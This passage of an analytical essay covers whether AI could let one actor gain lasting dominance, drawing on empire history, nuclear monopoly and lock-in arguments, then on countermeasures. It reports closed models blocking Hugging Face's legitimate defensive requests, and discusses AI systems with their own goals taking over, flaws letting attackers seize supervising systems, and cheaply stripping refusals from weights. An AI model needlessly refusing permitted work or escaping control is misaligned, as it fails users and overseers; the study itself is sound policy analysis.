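But a company may also choose not to press its advantage. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that holding Mythos back probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic has since postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. Tech Trenches doubts that this amounts to much, because only Anthropic knows the original schedule. If the delay is real, Anthropic is choosing to slow down, which the leader in the balls-and-bins model never does.

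### Who owns the chips

Computing power is more concentrated than the ability to build good models. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures cover a single moment, so they don't show whether concentration is rising.

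Different companies also lead different parts of the AI industry. Nvidia designs chips but depends on TSMC to make them, and neither sells a leading model. Owning the most chips has evidently not been enough to keep a company in front. Of the three companies with the most computing power, only Google was near the top of Artificial Analysis's model ranking in January, and it had slipped by September.

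Better training methods can make up for having far fewer chips. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that Magic, a company without a giant cluster of its own, matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation, for around $0.5 million. Magic then spent about $4 million on a larger model that predicted text better than every public open-weight base model. Such methods make it cheaper to follow the leaders, but a company with a hundred times as many chips can use the same methods to train a larger model. Chips may also matter more as AI takes over research, because each additional AI researcher needs chips both to run and to do experiments.

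### A lead in AI is not yet a lead in power

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could overrule the leading developer. On 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5 took first place, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

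Anthropic had the best public model and still lost. The order worked because American courts can reach Anthropic's staff, offices and bank accounts, and the government did not need Anthropic's permission to enforce its own rules.

The same government has had less success abroad. It could take an American model off the market within a day, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and its lead in AI has not made China stop distillation. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* argues that Washington's unpredictable decisions about access to American models are pushing customers towards Chinese ones. @IT cites an estimate that the Chinese share of companies' use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, though, and is popular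 with people looking for low prices. Closed models also took 96 percent of the revenue there from May to September 2025. Still, a state that restrains its leading AI company may shorten its country's lead.

A model that is a few months behind can also be good enough. When hackers attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company asked leading closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It defended itself with GLM, a weaker Chinese open-weight model that did not have those restrictions.

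### What a self-reinforcing lead would look like

The clearest sign of a widening lead would be one developer's margin over the runner-up growing across several generations of models, say from three months to five, eight and then thirteen. One long gap would prove little, because gaps open whenever a leader releases a model and close when followers respond. The comparison should use private tests and include unreleased models on both sides. It should also account for differences in chip supply. If export controls had halved a follower's supply, its growing lag would be evidence of the controls' effect, not of AI improving itself.

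Studies like METR's at several companies at once would show more. If AI tripled the leader's pace of research but only doubled the runner-up's, the gap between them would grow each year by a year's worth of progress at the old pace. If both had doubled their pace, as Anthropic and OpenAI may have done at different times for different reasons, the feedback would not favour either.

Finding out whether the lead is widening or closing may take too long. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, 5.1 at the start of September and 5.2 in November, or one every ten to twelve weeks. At that rate, four more generations would take about ten months, while the naive extrapolation that Cotra described reaches superintelligence within a year. If that extrapolation is roughly right, the public record will become convincing only when little time is left to act on it.

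A change in whether the government can overrule a developer might be visible sooner. In June, the government managed without Anthropic's best models for nineteen days. If it wanted to withdraw a model but couldn't because its armed forces or civil service depended on it, the developer would have gained power that test scores don't measure.

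## Once one actor dominates, does its dominance last?

An actor that could overrule everyone else might not keep that power. Nobody has dominated the whole world, so the evidence comes from empires that dominated smaller areas and from two periods when the United States had no equal. The empires eventually fell, and the American lead stopped growing. Some writers expect advanced AI to remove the causes of both.

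### How long empires last

Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, measured the territory of large states over five thousand years and counted how long each one kept more than half of its maximum area. Among the 78 that had since fallen below that level, the median was 130 years, and only 16 lasted 300 years or more. Better roads, writing and administration made empires much larger, but Taagepera found no trend over time in how long they lasted.

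States that grew slowly tended to last a little longer, though the correlation is weak. On average, a state that took 25 years to grow from 20 to 80 percent of its maximum area stayed large for about 125 years, and one that took 100 years stayed large for about 250. These figures don't support the idea that a very fast rise leads to long dominance.

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found that an old empire was as likely to collapse in any given year as a young one. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found the same in a larger set of 168 empires, which lasted 298 years on average. At that rate, an empire has a 71 percent chance of surviving the next century, whatever its age.

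If holding power made an empire steadily harder to overthrow, its risk of collapse would fall with age. The average risk among surviving empires should fall even if no individual empire became safer, because the weakest collapse first, as with new dictators. A constant average risk is therefore a hint that a typical empire becomes more fragile as it ages. But 168 cases are too few to rule out a modest trend in either direction, and the result depends on what counts as one empire. In Ciliberti's data, Rome and Byzantium are a single state, but each Chinese dynasty is a separate one.

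A region can still be dominated by one actor after an empire ends. When the Manchus replaced the Ming dynasty, for example, China still had one ruler. So the dominant position can last much longer than any of its occupants, and these lifespans are better evidence of how long occupants last than of how long the position does.

### Cost, division and imitation

Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that a state expands until the next conquest would cost more than it brings in. Suppose a first province yields 10 a year and costs 4 to hold, and each further province yields 1 less and costs 1 more. The fourth yields 7 and costs 7, and a fifth would cost more than it yields, so a sensible ruler stops at four. If the neighbours then learn to fight better and every province costs 2 more to hold, the fourth loses 2 a year. The ruler may keep it anyway, for fear that a retreat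 would encourage more attacks.

A leading state takes on commitments while it is rich and must keep paying for them after other economies begin to grow faster. The historian Paul Kennedy called this "imperial overstretch" in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). He suggested that the United States was in danger of it, but it was the Soviet Union that broke up four years later. By most Western estimates, the Soviet Union had been spending more than a tenth of its output on its armed forces.

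An empire can also break up without being conquered. By Taagepera's measurements, the Mongol empire covered 24 million square kilometres in 1309, when its parts were last formally united. A year later the largest remaining piece covered 11 million. Genghis Khan's descendants had been fighting one another since the 1260s.

Britain lost its lead largely because others copied it. Until 1824, British law forbade skilled workers to emigrate, but Samuel Slater left in 1789 and built cotton-spinning machines in Rhode Island from memory. Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from 23 percent in 1880 to 14 percent in 1913, while the American share rose from 15 to 32 percent, according to Kennedy's book. Yet the British empire kept growing until about 1920, so a country's territory can expand for decades after its relative economic strength has begun to decline.

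### The nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States did not use its four-year nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and the monopoly did not deter the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948. One reason is that the American arsenal was tiny until the monopoly was nearly over. The table gives official totals for the American arsenal and common estimates for the Soviet one.

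| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |

These bombs were also hard to use. In April 1947 David Lilienthal, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, told President Truman that none were assembled. A trained team needed about two days to put one together, and in 1948 only about thirty aircraft could carry them.

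In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but they did not expect it to make the Soviet government surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. The United States had cut its own forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million.

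Several prominent people still wanted to act before the American nuclear monopoly ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the threat of war to force the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons. Truman's government tried to negotiate such control in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused.

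In April 1950, NSC 68, a review of American strategy, considered and rejected a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. It argued that bombing alone would not bring surrender, that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. That August, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the government disowned his speech.

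American leaders had also expected their nuclear monopoly to last longer. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had sped up the Soviet work, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design.

The United States couldn't overrule everyone else even when only it had the atomic bomb, so that period can't show what a truly dominant actor would do. The mid-1950s are a better test of restraint, because by 1954 the United States had about eleven times as many bombs as the Soviet Union. In 1953, President Eisenhower privately wondered whether his country had a duty to fight while it was still ahead. He ruled it out, and asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government.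 A country with an army of obedient machines would have an answer that the United States lacked in 1954.

### The United States after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, many scholars expected other countries to combine against the one remaining superpower, or new rivals to rise within a decade or two. William Wohlforth disagreed in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), arguing that no earlier leading state had been so far ahead in economic, military and technological strength at once, and that the gap was too large for any realistic alliance to close. He also argued that because the leading state seemed likely to win a conflict, it would have less reason to fight and other states would have less reason to challenge it.

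Wohlforth also argued that geography favours the United States, which has oceans on both sides and weak neighbours, while every possible rival is close to other strong states. If China armed itself, Japan, India and Russia would feel threatened long before the United States did, and would try to hold China back. He therefore expected American primacy to last for decades.

Wohlforth's prediction about America's rank has held up well so far. No alliance has matched American strength, and in 2024 the United States accounted for 37 percent of the world's military spending, compared with an estimated 12 percent for China. Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that the world was still unipolar, though less so than before. Other scholars now think the world has two leading powers.

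But the American lead did not compound. The country's share of world output, at market exchange rates, was about 26 percent in 1991, 32 percent in 2001, 21 percent in 2011 and 26 percent in 2024. Much of that movement reflects changes in the dollar's value. China's share rose from under 2 percent to around a sixth, and adjusted for China's lower prices, its economy overtook America's in the mid-2010s.

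The United States helped this happen by supporting China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, and American companies built factories there and trained the workers. The companies did so because it was profitable. Davidson doubts that a country leading in AI would keep its technology at home, because sharing it abroad would be profitable too.

American forces also found it easier to remove governments than to replace them. They took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003. In 2001 they drove the Taliban from power in Afghanistan in about two months, but the Taliban retook Kabul twenty years later. A project at Brown University estimates that the wars that followed the September 2001 attacks cost about $8 trillion, including future care for veterans.

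An actor with a quarter of world output can't overrule all the others combined, so this was a long lead rather than dominance. It is good evidence that being far ahead isn't enough to make a country's share rise, but weaker evidence about a country that already holds most of the world's power and only needs to keep it.

### Successors and outsiders

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why the most oppressive governments of the twentieth century did not last. He points out that communist rule in the Soviet Union and China was most secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, which counts against the usual answer that these governments fell because their economies failed. He thinks communist rule softened because later leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth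 to maintain it.

Caplan thinks these leaders changed their minds largely because they could compare their own countries with others. News of richer and freer societies leaked in, and senior officials saw those societies for themselves. A government can shut out the world, as North Korea has, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and it eventually falls so far behind that its neighbours could remove it at little risk.

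A totalitarian world state would escape this dilemma. It could stop all progress without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have no other country to admire. Caplan adds that a few totalitarian states could escape it nearly as well if they divided the world among themselves, as in George Orwell's *1984*, since each would have to keep up only with other stagnant societies.

Caplan thinks technology matters more for choosing reliable successors than for watching the public, which totalitarian governments already controlled. Brain scans or genetic tests might identify party members with secret doubts, and life extension might make successors unnecessary. He thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine could have kept them in perfect health.

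He gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1 percent if the number of countries never fell, and at 25 percent if it fell to one. He admits these numbers are guesses, but they show how much his fear depends on there being no other countries left. Even with a single world state, his estimate implies a 75 percent chance of avoiding this outcome.

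Caplan does not expect AI to create such a state. He thinks a world government would have to begin democratically, because with modern communications the first country to make a breakthrough could not keep it to itself for long enough. So he takes the fourth step of the argument seriously but doubts one of the main routes to the third.

His point about ageing is weaker than it looks. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, mentions an analysis by researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. Most dictators lose office in some other way before old age ends their rule. Longer lives would mainly help the few who, like Stalin and Mao, had already defeated everyone who could remove them.

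### Goals that machines preserve and enforce

Finnveden and colleagues make the most detailed case that dominance could become permanent. They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and that somebody already has unchallenged military and economic power. They conclude that an institution in that position could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years, though they don't claim that anyone will want to build such an institution.

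An institution first needs a record of what its founders wanted. Written constitutions are poor records because later judges have to guess how the drafters would have treated new cases. With AI, the founders could store a mind that understood their wishes and start a fresh copy whenever a hard case arose. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

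Digital records need not decay as old manuscripts do. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted between checks, and each check restores every copy to the majority version. The majority would be wrong about once in 3,400 checks with three copies, and about once in 100,000 with five. Each extra pair of copies makes an error many times rarer, and if the copies were kept on different continents, the data would survive a local disaster.

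An AI system that keeps learning may still come to want different things. Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequently resetting AI systems to an earlier version that the institution has already tested. For an important decision, the institution could run many copies of the original, give them the evidence in different orders and take a majority vote. If some argument kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could prevent them from hearing it. A very cautious institution might halt progress in philosophy and technology altogether, since it would have no rivals to fall behind.

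Enforcement would need loyal machines in place of soldiers and officials, and enough surveillance to stop anyone from building a rival force. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme version in which a separate AI system watches each person all the time. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 per person per year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost would drop to about $2,400 after twenty years, and a society with advanced AI might be far richer than ours and so better able to afford this.

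Like Bostrom's singleton, such an institution need not be a tyranny. It could, for example, protect elections and let everything else be changed only by vote, though the same methods would also work for a dictator.

### From ten years to forever

A dominant actor could secure lasting power in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can secure their position for only ten years. They use those years to find ways of securing the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be within reach, because AI able to complete the process could arrive within the time today's leaders can expect to stay in power.

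Whether the process lasts forever depends on how fast the risk of failure falls. Suppose the leaders have a 10 percent chance of failure in every period, however long the period is. They have a 48 percent chance of getting through the first seven periods, which total 1,270 years, but they will almost certainly fail eventually. If the chance of failure instead halves each period, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, they have about an 81 percent chance of never failing.

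MacAskill also expects people to gain more control over what later generations believe. Most future minds may be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and parents or governments might choose children's preferences too. A ruler whose subjects had all been designed to approve of the regime would not need to watch them. Even without a ruler, each generation might build its own moral views into the next, preventing the moral changes that new generations have usually brought.

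One of his mechanisms could lead to a terminal state with many actors and no dominant one. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, several powers could each hold what they had indefinitely.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will almost certainly end up in one. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance is 63 percent after a thousand years and over 99 percent after five thousand. But the argument doesn't establish which state it will be. If a lasting balance between several powers is more likely to come first, waiting is more likely to rule out single-actor dominance than to produce it.

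The argument also fails if dominance can end. Suppose dominance has a 0.1 percent chance of beginning each year and, once it has begun, about a 0.34 percent chance of ending each year, which is the historical rate for empires. In the long run, one actor dominates 23 percent of the time. If the yearly chance of ending drops to 0.0001 percent, that share rises to 99.9 percent, even though the chance of dominance beginning is unchanged.

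### Factions, faults and distance

These arguments treat "the institution" and "the leaders" as single actors, but the winning side would consist of people. Somebody would have to decide what the permanent goals are, who may start up the stored mind, and which summary of a case it is given. Since the result would bind everyone forever, they would have more reason to fight over it than over an ordinary constitution. They might instead use AI to enforce a compromise, which Finnveden and colleagues think could solve the commitment problem, but they would have to trust one another until that system was running.

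Copying the ruler might not remove factions either. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who fills the party leadership, the police and the army with copies of himself. But as Finnveden and colleagues note in discussing copies of human brains, people have partly selfish goals, so each copy might want the best for itself. A leadership of such copies seems unlikely to be stable. An AI system built to serve a single goal would avoid this conflict, if its designers knew how to build it.

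They do not yet know how to do that reliably. Finnveden and colleagues call this the less certain part of their case, although they think a dominant institution could take its time and be thorough. If it went wrong, they expect that AI systems with goals of their own would take over from the old ruler. Power would probably not return to many competing human powers, and dominance might continue under the AI systems.

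Keeping many copies also helps only if the copies fail independently. In the example with five copies, the chance of a wrong majority was about 1 in 100,000. If all five share a flaw that has a 1 percent chance of taking effect, the chance of failure is at least 1 percent, and adding more copies with the same flaw will not reduce it. An attacker who found such a flaw could take over the whole system at once, including the systems meant to supervise the rest. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about whether a dominant institution could be destroyed, because centralised power may be open to attacks that would do less harm if power were divided.

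An actor that settled other star systems would again face the difficulty of ruling at a distance, which Hume and Kant relied on in their arguments. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years to arrive. Finnveden and colleagues reply that settlements with perfectly preserved goals would not need orders and could resolve any differences by rules fixed in advance. The economist Robin Hanson instead describes a future in which colonies vary and the ones that spread fastest come to outnumber the rest.

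If star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill thinks they may be, a settlement that changed its goals could keep its independence, because the conditions that would let an owner hold a star forever would also protect a rebel who had taken one. A dominant actor that wanted to stay dominant might therefore have to forbid settlement, or be certain before the first ship left that its machines would keep its goals. Once independent groups had set out in different directions, a single authority might never be able to reunite them.

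### An outcome without a precedent

No government has ever made its rule permanent, and some of the people who worry most about such "lock-in" admit that the argument for it is weak. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* (2021), Holden Karnofsky called his own earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes the obstacles as serious, since a regime would have to gain dominance and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change.

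Finnveden and colleagues argue that past instability is weak evidence that future dominance would end, because it had causes that technology could remove. Invasion requires outsiders, succession requires a ruler's death, and most coups require disloyal soldiers. This is a fair reply to anyone who only points out that every empire has fallen. But they drew their list of causes from the past, and a society run by AI could fail in ways that no earlier society could.

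Even if technology eliminated three-quarters of the risk that empires have faced, their average lifespan would rise only from about 300 years to about 1,200. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a dominant actor would need to cut the historical risk nearly five-thousandfold, so even a rare kind of failure that nobody had foreseen would be enough to end its dominance. An even chance of lasting a thousand years would require only a fivefold cut. The case for dominance that outlives everyone now alive is therefore much stronger than the case for permanent dominance.

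## What would stop the slide, and at what cost?

Six conditions can make the argument that one actor ends up with everything fail. Power still makes further gains easier under all six, but they affect later steps in the argument by keeping the leader's share from rising, stopping the rise before the leader dominates, or ending its dominance.

| Condition | Step it breaks |
|---|---|
| Returns that diminish with size | The leader's share rises |
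| Diffusion of techniques to followers | The leader's share rises |
| Regular loss or redistribution of power | The leader's share rises; dominance lasts |
| Coalitions whose members can commit | Nothing halts the rise |
| Outsiders whom the leader can't reach | Nothing halts the rise; dominance lasts |
| Rules that the strong can't change alone | Nothing halts the rise; dominance lasts |

### What has produced these conditions

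Some diminishing returns arise naturally, as when an army weakens with distance, and laws can create others. Germany has about 150 times as many people as Malta but only 16 times as many seats in the European Parliament. In the balls-and-bins formula, that corresponds to an exponent p of about 0.55, well below the level at which a leader's share grows.

Governments can also force a leader to share its techniques. In 1956 the American telephone monopoly Bell (AT&T) settled an antitrust suit by agreeing to license nearly 8,000 existing patents for free. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that this led to a lasting rise in innovation in other industries but had no effect in telecommunications, where Bell could still shut competitors out. Sharing a technique does little if the leader still controls the customers or machines that a follower needs.

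Term limits regularly remove officials from power, but they don't limit the office itself or the organisation that fills it. From 1934, Mexico's presidents had enormous authority for a single six-year term and then had to leave. None of them became dictator for life, but their party governed from 1929 to 2000.

Regular loss can also backfire. In Papazyan's model, a dictator ends up with less power if power decays faster or takes more resources to keep. But higher upkeep makes equality among strong contenders more fragile. In the earlier simulation, equality could last among up to 12 contenders, but raising the marginal cost of upkeep from 0.3 to 0.4 cut that number to 8. A tax on political spending might therefore weaken a ruler but also lead some rivals to give up.

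Coalitions hold together better when members give up the means to turn on one another. France, West Germany and four neighbours agreed in 1951 to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, so that none could easily rearm in secret. American troops in West Germany probably reassured the French at least as much.

Seas and mountains protected the outsiders who kept some regions divided. Nuclear-armed submarines now offer similar protection. Britain has had one hidden at sea at all times since 1969, so even a much stronger state would risk terrible losses by trying to conquer it. That protection would weaken if better sensors or AI made submarines easy to find.

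Rules restrain powerful people only if others will apply them. In 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt tried to add judges to the US Supreme Court, which had struck down many of his laws. His party held more than three-quarters of the seats in Congress and could have passed the change by an ordinary vote, but enough of its senators opposed the plan to defeat it. In El Salvador, legislators from President Nayib Bukele's party voted in 2021 to replace all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber.

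Papazyan cites work by Acemoglu and Robinson suggesting that elites can use informal power, such as money and connections, to get around formal rules. Firms may do this too. Valletti (2025), in *Political Power and Market Power*, reports that American mergers over two decades were often followed by a large and lasting increase in lobbying and campaign contributions. The mergers may not have caused all of the increase, because companies that already planned to lobby more may also have been more likely to merge. Still, competition law is less secure if the firms it is meant to restrain help write it.

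### Spreading AI more widely

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to force a return to diffusion. His self-published December 2025 essay, *Balance of Power*, argues that inefficiency and the movement of people and ideas to rivals used to hold large organisations back. Automation makes a large organisation easier to run, and a company can sell the use of a product while keeping control of it and hiding how it works.

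Buterin suggests governments could follow the example of the European Union's rule that phones must use a standard charging socket, and of bans on contracts that stop employees from joining competitors. He suggests taxing products according to how closed they are, with no tax on companies that share their technology. He also proposes building tools that work with a dominant company's product without the company's permission.

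A rule requiring developers to publish their models has to suit the pace of progress. If capabilities doubled every month and developers had to publish each model a year after finishing it, the leader's newest model would be about 4,000 times as capable as the newest one available to everyone, and the rule would do almost nothing to prevent dominance.

Vincent and colleagues doubt that open models are enough. The best closed models may stay ahead, and using or profiting from an open model takes capital. They propose that journalists, researchers, artists and others who produce information bargain collectively with AI companies over its use. A company can do without any one newspaper but not all of them, so together they could demand payment, reports on how the company uses their work, and limits on what it builds.

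This is a coalition of the weak, and it has the usual free-rider problem, since a publisher that makes a separate deal can profit from the others' refusal. Vincent and colleagues want governments to state clearly that such joint bargaining doesn't break competition law. They also want producers to close off the ways companies now get their work without paying. The larger doubt is how long the bargaining power would last, because models that learn by practising on tasks a machine can check need less new writing from people.

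Wider access also increases the risk of misuse. Suppose everyone who holds a certain system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe with it, perhaps by making a biological weapon. The yearly risk is 0.1 percent with one holder and 63 percent with a thousand independent holders. A monopoly looks much safer by this measure, but it leaves out what the one holder might do on purpose when nobody else can resist.

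Buterin proposes developing defences, such as vaccines and secure software, faster than the means of attack. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise giving them to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and outside auditors. It also suggests building data centres in democracies other than the United States. If a dozen bodies had access, none would have a monopoly and there would be few enough to watch, but everyone else would still depend on those dozen not joining forces.

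### Making a coup harder

Sharing AI with auditors won't stop a president whose army already runs on AI systems that obey only the president. To guard against this, Forethought recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, which would replace the refusals that used to come from soldiers and officials. 80,000 Hours adds audits to detect secret loyalties and tighter security inside AI companies to prevent tampering with models during development.

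An AI system that refuses unlawful orders needs a way to tell what is lawful. After Bukele's party replaced El Salvador's top judges, the new judges ruled that he could run for re-election despite the constitutional ban. A system trained to follow the courts would have helped him, while one trained to follow its own reading of the constitution would have gone against a court's ruling. Most people would be uneasy about the second design too, especially if a private company had trained it.

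Requiring several bodies to approve any dangerous use can avoid reliance on a single judgement. Suppose three bodies each have a 10 percent chance of falling under a plotter's control and a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate request. If all three must agree, a plotter has only a 0.1 percent chance of controlling them all, but they block 14 percent of legitimate requests. If any two are enough, the plotter's chance rises to 2.8 percent, but the bodies block less than 1 percent of legitimate requests. These figures assume that the bodies fail independently, which they won't if all three rely on advice from the same AI model.

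Transparency about how companies and governments use AI internally also helps, by making secret steps toward power easier to notice. In the earlier example of a dictator who must take four steps unnoticed, raising the allies' chance of noticing each one from 25 to 50 percent cuts the dictator's chance of success from 32 to 6 percent. Protecting employees who report abuses would help for the same reason. But publishing too much could also help foreign spies and competitors, which is an argument for giving access to inspectors who are bound to secrecy.

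These safeguards can also shift the danger from one actor to another. 80,000 Hours points out that more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so. Similarly, a reader of Forethought's report wrote on LessWrong that leaders who fear an AI-enabled coup might install their own allies to supervise the laboratories, so that any coup would at least come from their own side.

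### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Other countries could also try to stop a leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence that they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying and secretly disrupting the training of models, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. Because each great power could do this to the others, none would expect to succeed.

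This is balancing by states that the leader can't safely punish. They don't need to trust one another, but they do need to know when to act. The forecaster Peter Wildeford and other critics object that AI progress is much harder to observe than a missile launch, that no clear line separates an acceptable project from an intolerable one, and that sabotage may fail. A developer with a copy of its model stored elsewhere might resume work within days. A state unsure whether it could succeed later may attack too early, over a project that would never have produced dominance.

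Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists and hostile smaller states. Together, their proposals would preserve a balance among a few great powers and keep everyone else weak, which is an oligarchy in Papazyan's terms.

### Can the leader promise restraint?

A less violent approach is for the leader to convince the others they have nothing to fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could commit itself not to threaten another country's survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They see this as in the United States' own interest, because a frightened rival might start a war to stop American AI development.

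In one model adapted from Fearon's work, State A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and may be either restrained or aggressive. State B can't tell which, and must decide whether to attack before it is too late. Suppose dominance is worth 1,000 to an aggressive A. If A gives up 200 now as a sign of good faith, B learns nothing, because an aggressive A would also give up 200 for the time to gain 1,000. If A instead makes a promise and would lose 200 by breaking it, an aggressive A will promise, wait, break its word and still gain 800. The promise is credible only if A would lose at least 1,000 by breaking it.

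Penalties that large are hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, and a country that dominates the world doesn't need to care much about its reputation abroad. A sum that seems huge today might be trivial to a country made rich by AI. Its intentions could also change, since a new president may want different things, or the same president may want more as more becomes possible.

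The United States could try to create a larger penalty for breaking its promise by placing assets under another country's control. Patell and Guest suggest housing many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control. Americans could keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The United States might try to capture the chips while attacking its rival, but attacking two targets at once is harder than attacking one.

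Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, and systems that would automatically disable important American assets if the United States struck first. Their precedent for automatic punishment is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The sanctions did return in September 2025, over Russian and Chinese objections. But Iran was much weaker than the states punishing it, and these proposals would have to restrain the strongest state.

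Some of their other proposals need no new technology. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike, but the wording would matter. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

All of these measures depend on the rival being able to check them. The United States could have outbuilt Britain and Japan, but at the Washington Conference of 1921 and 1922 it offered to scrap 30 large warships, half of them still under construction, if both countries also cut their fleets. The resulting treaty lasted until the end of 1936, partly because battleships are hard to hide. A rival would find it much harder to confirm that no secret data centre exists. It would also find it much harder to confirm that nobody has removed a model's refusal to plan an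 invasion, because anyone with access to the model's weights can remove it cheaply.

But reassurance may not need to be perfect. Suppose a rival will go to war if it sees more than a 10 percent chance that the United States will destroy its independence. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it will stay at peace only if it thinks the chance of the United States using the advantage that way is 10 percent or less. If it instead gives even odds that such an advantage is possible, and even odds that the United States would get it if so, it will stay at peace even if it thinks the chance of abuse is as high as 40 percent. Modest measures might bring the rival's estimate below that level. If the rival expects to catch up, the measures need to last only until it does.

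Restraint also carries risks. Patell and Guest warn that new rules about AI-made weapons could speed up the race by suggesting that such weapons are close. A method for making every future AI system respect other countries' sovereignty could also lock in much worse principles. And restraint doesn't stop the leader's share from rising. The others survive because the leader has bound itself, and if that commitment fails, they may by then be too weak to object.

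### Sharing the benefits and signing agreements

The leader could also give others part of what it gains. The Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, would have AI companies promise in advance to donate a share of any extraordinarily large profits. This would make losing the race less frightening, so followers would have less reason to take risks to avoid it.

Income is not the same as power, so benefit sharing changes the balance of power only if the recipients get something they can keep and use without permission, such as factories, chips or trained engineers. A country with 70 percent of world output that gives away a fifth of its share every year still keeps 56 percent. It would have to give away more than 28 percent of its share to fall below half. Even then it could stop paying whenever it liked, after the recipients had grown used to the money.

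But recipients who can use a gift without permission can also use it for war. In the 1950s Canada gave India a research reactor on the understanding that India would use it only for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear explosion, in 1974. The donor's best protection against this is to keep some control over the gift, but that control makes the gift less useful as a check on the donor.

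The newest proposal for an international agreement is the "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain plans to seek during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced the plan on 30 November 2026. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

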